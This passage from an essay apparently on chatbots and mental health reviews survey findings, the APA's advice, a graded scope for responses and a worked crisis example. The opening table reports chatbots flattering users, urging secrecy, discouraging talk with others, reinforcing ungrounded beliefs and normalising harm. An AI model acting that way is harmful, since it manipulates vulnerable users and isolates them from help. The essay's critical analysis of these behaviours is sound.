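| Acted like a human therapist | 83.7% | 33.9% | 19.4% |
| Encouraged the person to keep talking with it | 77.2% | 33.3% | 13.7% |
| Discouraged talking to others, or urged secrecy | 14.4% | 20.7% | 58.6% |
| Claimed to have feelings or thoughts | 47.5% | 18.5% | 51.1% |
| Reinforced an ungrounded belief | 46.0% | 15.2% | 60.9% |
| Encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour | 28.2% | 14.5% | 74.5% |
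| Gave generic or repetitive replies | 81.2% | 8.1% | 64.4% |
| Agreed with everything | 73.8% | 6.8% | 68.5% |

These views help show what people find helpful, but they are a poor guide to what is safe. For example, most people who had been promised confidentiality approved of the promise, although an AI assistant can't guarantee it. But participants also rated honesty the most important of seven qualities in a reply, with an average of 4.46 out of 5, while warmth came last with 3.99.

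Generic replies correlated with bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone, nearly as strongly as excessive agreement did (0.37 and 0.39, respectively). One participant reported feeling worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it.

### Whether people follow a referral

Chatbots suggested professional or crisis support to nearly everyone in the survey, and most people approved. But Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between this suggestion and contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). People whose chatbot suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was also more closely associated with contacting a professional than suggesting professional help was.

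Recommending friends may appear more effective than recommending therapists for reasons other than the advice itself. People with close friends tend to mention them, which gives the chatbot someone to suggest. Most participants already had a professional, so a referral could add little. Chatbots may also suggest crisis services mainly to people in the worst state, who may find it hardest to follow the advice. The interval for professional referral is also wide enough to include a worthwhile effect.

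The finding fits with results from crisis lines, where only about a quarter of callers not already in treatment had followed through on a mental health referral two weeks later. Mentioning a service is a weak intervention. Suggesting that the user also contact a trusted person has almost no downside, provided that person is safe to contact.

Participants also ranked six replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it:

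- acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources
- show crisis resources immediately
- connect the person to a human immediately
- ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources
- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay present while offering options
- continue the conversation, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear.

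Acknowledging the person and then showing resources ranked highest, ahead of showing resources immediately. People disagreed about an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers then compared the first three replies, which offer resources or a handoff, with the last three, which continue the conversation. They subtracted the average rank of one set from that of the other, giving a score from −3 to +3, with positive numbers favouring resources or a handoff. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts +0.54, and those with two or more signs of high risk +0.07. On average, the last group was close to indifferent to escalation, not opposed to it. But its members were the most likely to need emergency help, and they favoured escalation less than the other groups did.

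The survey can't show that any of these replies keeps people safe. It collected everyone's answers at one point in time, so it can't establish whether chatbots made people worse or people who were already getting worse received worse replies. Participants had to remember a year of conversations that the researchers never saw, and the analysis did not distinguish between models. The sample is missing people who had died or were too ill to complete an online survey. The ranking also concerned an imaginary person, and someone in a real crisis might want something else.

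### A graded scope

The table sets out one possible scope for a general-purpose assistant. Lines marked "evidence" have some support from studies of people, though that support is often weak or indirect. The rest are marked "judgement".

| Situation | The assistant may | It must not | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday distress, such as a breakup or a bad week at work | Listen, help organise thoughts and suggest simple steps (evidence) | Flatter the person or press for painful details (evidence) | Suggest a trusted friend or relative (evidence); no routine professional referral (judgement) |
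| Symptoms that last over two weeks or stop the person managing daily life | Also offer simple exercises, such as planning activities (evidence), and help prepare for an appointment (judgement) | Diagnose, advise changing medication or keep repeating the same reassurance (judgement) | Suggest a doctor or therapist, and ask what makes that difficult (judgement) |
| Signs of mania, psychosis, an eating disorder or abuse | Acknowledge fear, ask about safety and gently question a false belief (judgement) | Build on a delusion (evidence), give weight-loss advice or send someone to a possible abuser (judgement) | Same-day medical help for mania or psychosis; a doctor soon for an eating disorder; a specialist service for abuse (judgement) |
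| Suicidal thoughts or intent | Ask directly about both (evidence) and stay while the person gets help (judgement) | Discuss methods, promise secrecy or assume that a displayed number means help (judgement) | For thoughts, a crisis line and a trusted person; for intent, emergency help now (judgement) |
| A user under 18 | Listen, and help them decide which adult to tell (judgement) | Assume that a parent is safe, or pose as a friend or partner (judgement) | Bring in a trusted adult earlier than for an adult user (evidence) |

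The evidence is best for everyday distress, because most trials of lay counsellors and chatbots involved people with mild or moderate problems. People with such problems don't necessarily need a referral. The World Health Organization expects most people to recover well even after a disaster if they have their basic needs met and some support.

A diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms to last two weeks, so that is a reasonable point for an assistant to suggest seeing a doctor. Someone who can't get out of bed after four days should be referred without waiting that long. The evidence for simple exercises comes mostly from programmes with supervisors, which is one reason to suggest an appointment rather than rely on the exercises alone.

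The line on reassurance comes from a warning in the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) about users with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Suppose someone asks for the ninth time in one night whether a headache means a brain tumour. Each answer may calm them for a few minutes but make the next question more likely. It would be kinder to point out the pattern and suggest that they raise it with a doctor.

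The trials mostly excluded people with mania or psychosis, so they provide almost no evidence that an assistant can help them. Chat logs provide some evidence that it can harm them. The case for a narrow scope therefore rests partly on a lack of evidence, and better evidence could justify a wider one. There is slightly more evidence for eating disorders. *Mental health first aid for eating disorders*, a pilot study of a course for the public, found that trainees became better at recognising these disorders. In some cases the people they helped sought appropriate treatment, and the study found no sign of harm. These results support an assistant recognising eating disorders and referring people for treatment, but not treating the disorders itself.

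Asking about suicide has better support, since a randomised trial found that screening questions did not make young people more distressed. The distinction between suicidal thoughts and intent follows lay counselling programmes, where someone with more training could assess the danger. An assistant usually has no such colleague, so it should involve another person sooner.

The case for referring minors earlier rests on weak evidence that training matters more with anxious and depressed teenagers. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed only adults, but their younger participants reported more reliance on AI and more harm-facilitating behaviour without using AI more often. The American Psychological Association says young people may trust AI too much. It also recognises that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some of them, such as those with unsafe homes, which is a reason not to turn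 them away.

### One conversation through the grades

In the earlier example, a person's relationship ended on Sunday and she has hardly slept since. On the first night, the assistant offers sympathy and simple advice on sleep, but doesn't ask her to recount the final argument. If she writes that her ex never cared about her, the assistant can acknowledge how much that hurts without agreeing that it's true.

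The assistant then asks whether there is anyone she would like to see. She mentions her sister but doesn't want to bother her, because her sister has a new baby. The assistant could offer to help her write a two-line message asking whether her sister has half an hour free this week. Her sister can still say no, which may make it easier to ask. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest testing this kind of help, and cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them.

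Three weeks later she returns to the conversation. She is sleeping about four hours a night and has missed several days of work. The assistant now suggests seeing a doctor and asks what might get in the way. She says her problem isn't serious enough. The assistant can reply that missing work for lack of sleep is a good reason to go, and offer to turn what she has told it into a short list to read out at the appointment.

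While they are making the list, she mentions that her ex has been waiting outside her office and used to check her phone every night. The assistant first asks whether he can still get into her phone, because he might read the conversation or see a saved list. It tells her that following someone and monitoring their phone can be abuse, asks whether she is in danger tonight, and gives the number of a domestic violence service. It does not urge her to confront him, because it has too little information about what he might do.

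Later that evening she writes that everyone would be better off without her. The assistant asks directly whether she is thinking about killing herself. If she replies that the thought comes and goes but she has no plan and doesn't intend to act on it, the conversation can continue. The assistant gives her a crisis line, asks whether her sister could come over or stay on the phone, and checks whether anything has changed before she leaves the conversation.

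If she replies that she intends to do it tonight, the assistant drops every other subject. In short messages, it asks her to call emergency services or a crisis line now and to go to where another person is. If the product can connect her to a counsellor, the assistant should offer to do so. Otherwise it stays in the conversation while she calls and asks whether she got through. If the line is busy, it should give her another option immediately.

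Suppose instead that she is 16 and the days she missed were school days. The assistant would have asked on the first night which adult she trusts, who could be a parent, an aunt or a teacher. Once she had slept poorly for three weeks, the assistant would help her tell that adult, who could then arrange the appointment. It couldn't promise that the adult would keep everything secret.

### The American Psychological Association's advice and the bridge-only view

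Much of this scope matches the American Psychological Association's position. The association wants chatbots to disclose that they are not human, avoid flattery, interrupt harmful conversations and give clear contact details for human crisis services. It considers chatbots' handling of crises limited and unpredictable. It accepts that they may be a useful addition to ongoing therapy, and does not ask them to refuse all emotional support.

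That leaves out people who have no therapist. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of this group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. The association rightly calls for more investment in human care, but these people need some kind of answer in the meantime.

The American Psychological Association recommends limiting an assistant's memory so that users don't come to feel they are in a continuous relationship with it. But without a record of earlier conversations, an assistant can't determine whether a user has had one bad night or is in a third bad week. One compromise would be a short summary of dates and symptoms that the user can read, correct and delete, and that doesn't present the assistant as a friend.

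Psychologists themselves seem to distinguish between users. In the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey, reported in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 54% of respondents were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% were concerned about certain patients. The response rate was very low, but these answers fit a graded scope better than one rule for everyone.

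On the bridge-only view, an assistant should only thank the person, show some empathy and refer them to a human. Many of the practitioners who judged chatbot replies to vulnerable young people leaned this way. Mortali and Da Silva, of the New York City branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, argue that AI should never replace crisis support. Their list of people to contact includes friends, relatives and peer supporters as well as clinicians, so they evidently accept lay help in a crisis as long as it comes from a human.

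The bridge-only view and the graded scope lead to nearly the same response to someone with suicidal intent. They differ more for someone who can't sleep after a breakup, who may not need a service and may not have one available. Someone who turned to AI to avoid burdening others may also need to talk about that worry before they will contact anyone. Supporting them first could be a better way to connect them with other help than repeating the referral, though no trial has compared the two.

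### Missed risk and over-referral

The strongest objection to a graded scope is that the assistant will sometimes put people in the wrong grade. Among the 107 people in the survey who considered it very or extremely important for AI to help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it did so often or almost every time, and the rest said it did so less often.

Mistakes are unavoidable when software screens users for suicide risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150 in every 100,000. If software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it finds 135, misses 15 and wrongly flags about 1,000. If a more cautious setting detects 98% and wrongly flags 5%, it misses only three people but wrongly flags about 5,000.

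Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the assistant responds to them. Sending police to 5,000 homes would be terrible, but asking 5,000 people whether they have had thoughts of suicide would do little harm. The assistant should therefore ask on slight evidence and call for emergency help only on strong evidence. Some people will still hide their intent or lie about it, but a blanket refusal would also miss many of them because it gives them no reason to say more.

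Over-referral also has drawbacks. If an assistant gives a hotline number at every mention of sadness, people may learn to ignore the number or stop mentioning how they feel. Those who fear what a professional might do have a further reason to keep quiet. Services are also scarce. Varadarajan and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024. Referring many people who would recover without professional help could lengthen the wait for those who need it.

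No setting avoids both errors. A developer could choose a setting more sensibly by following up a sample of consenting users in each grade and recording who got worse without a referral, who contacted someone after being referred, and who stopped talking about their distress.
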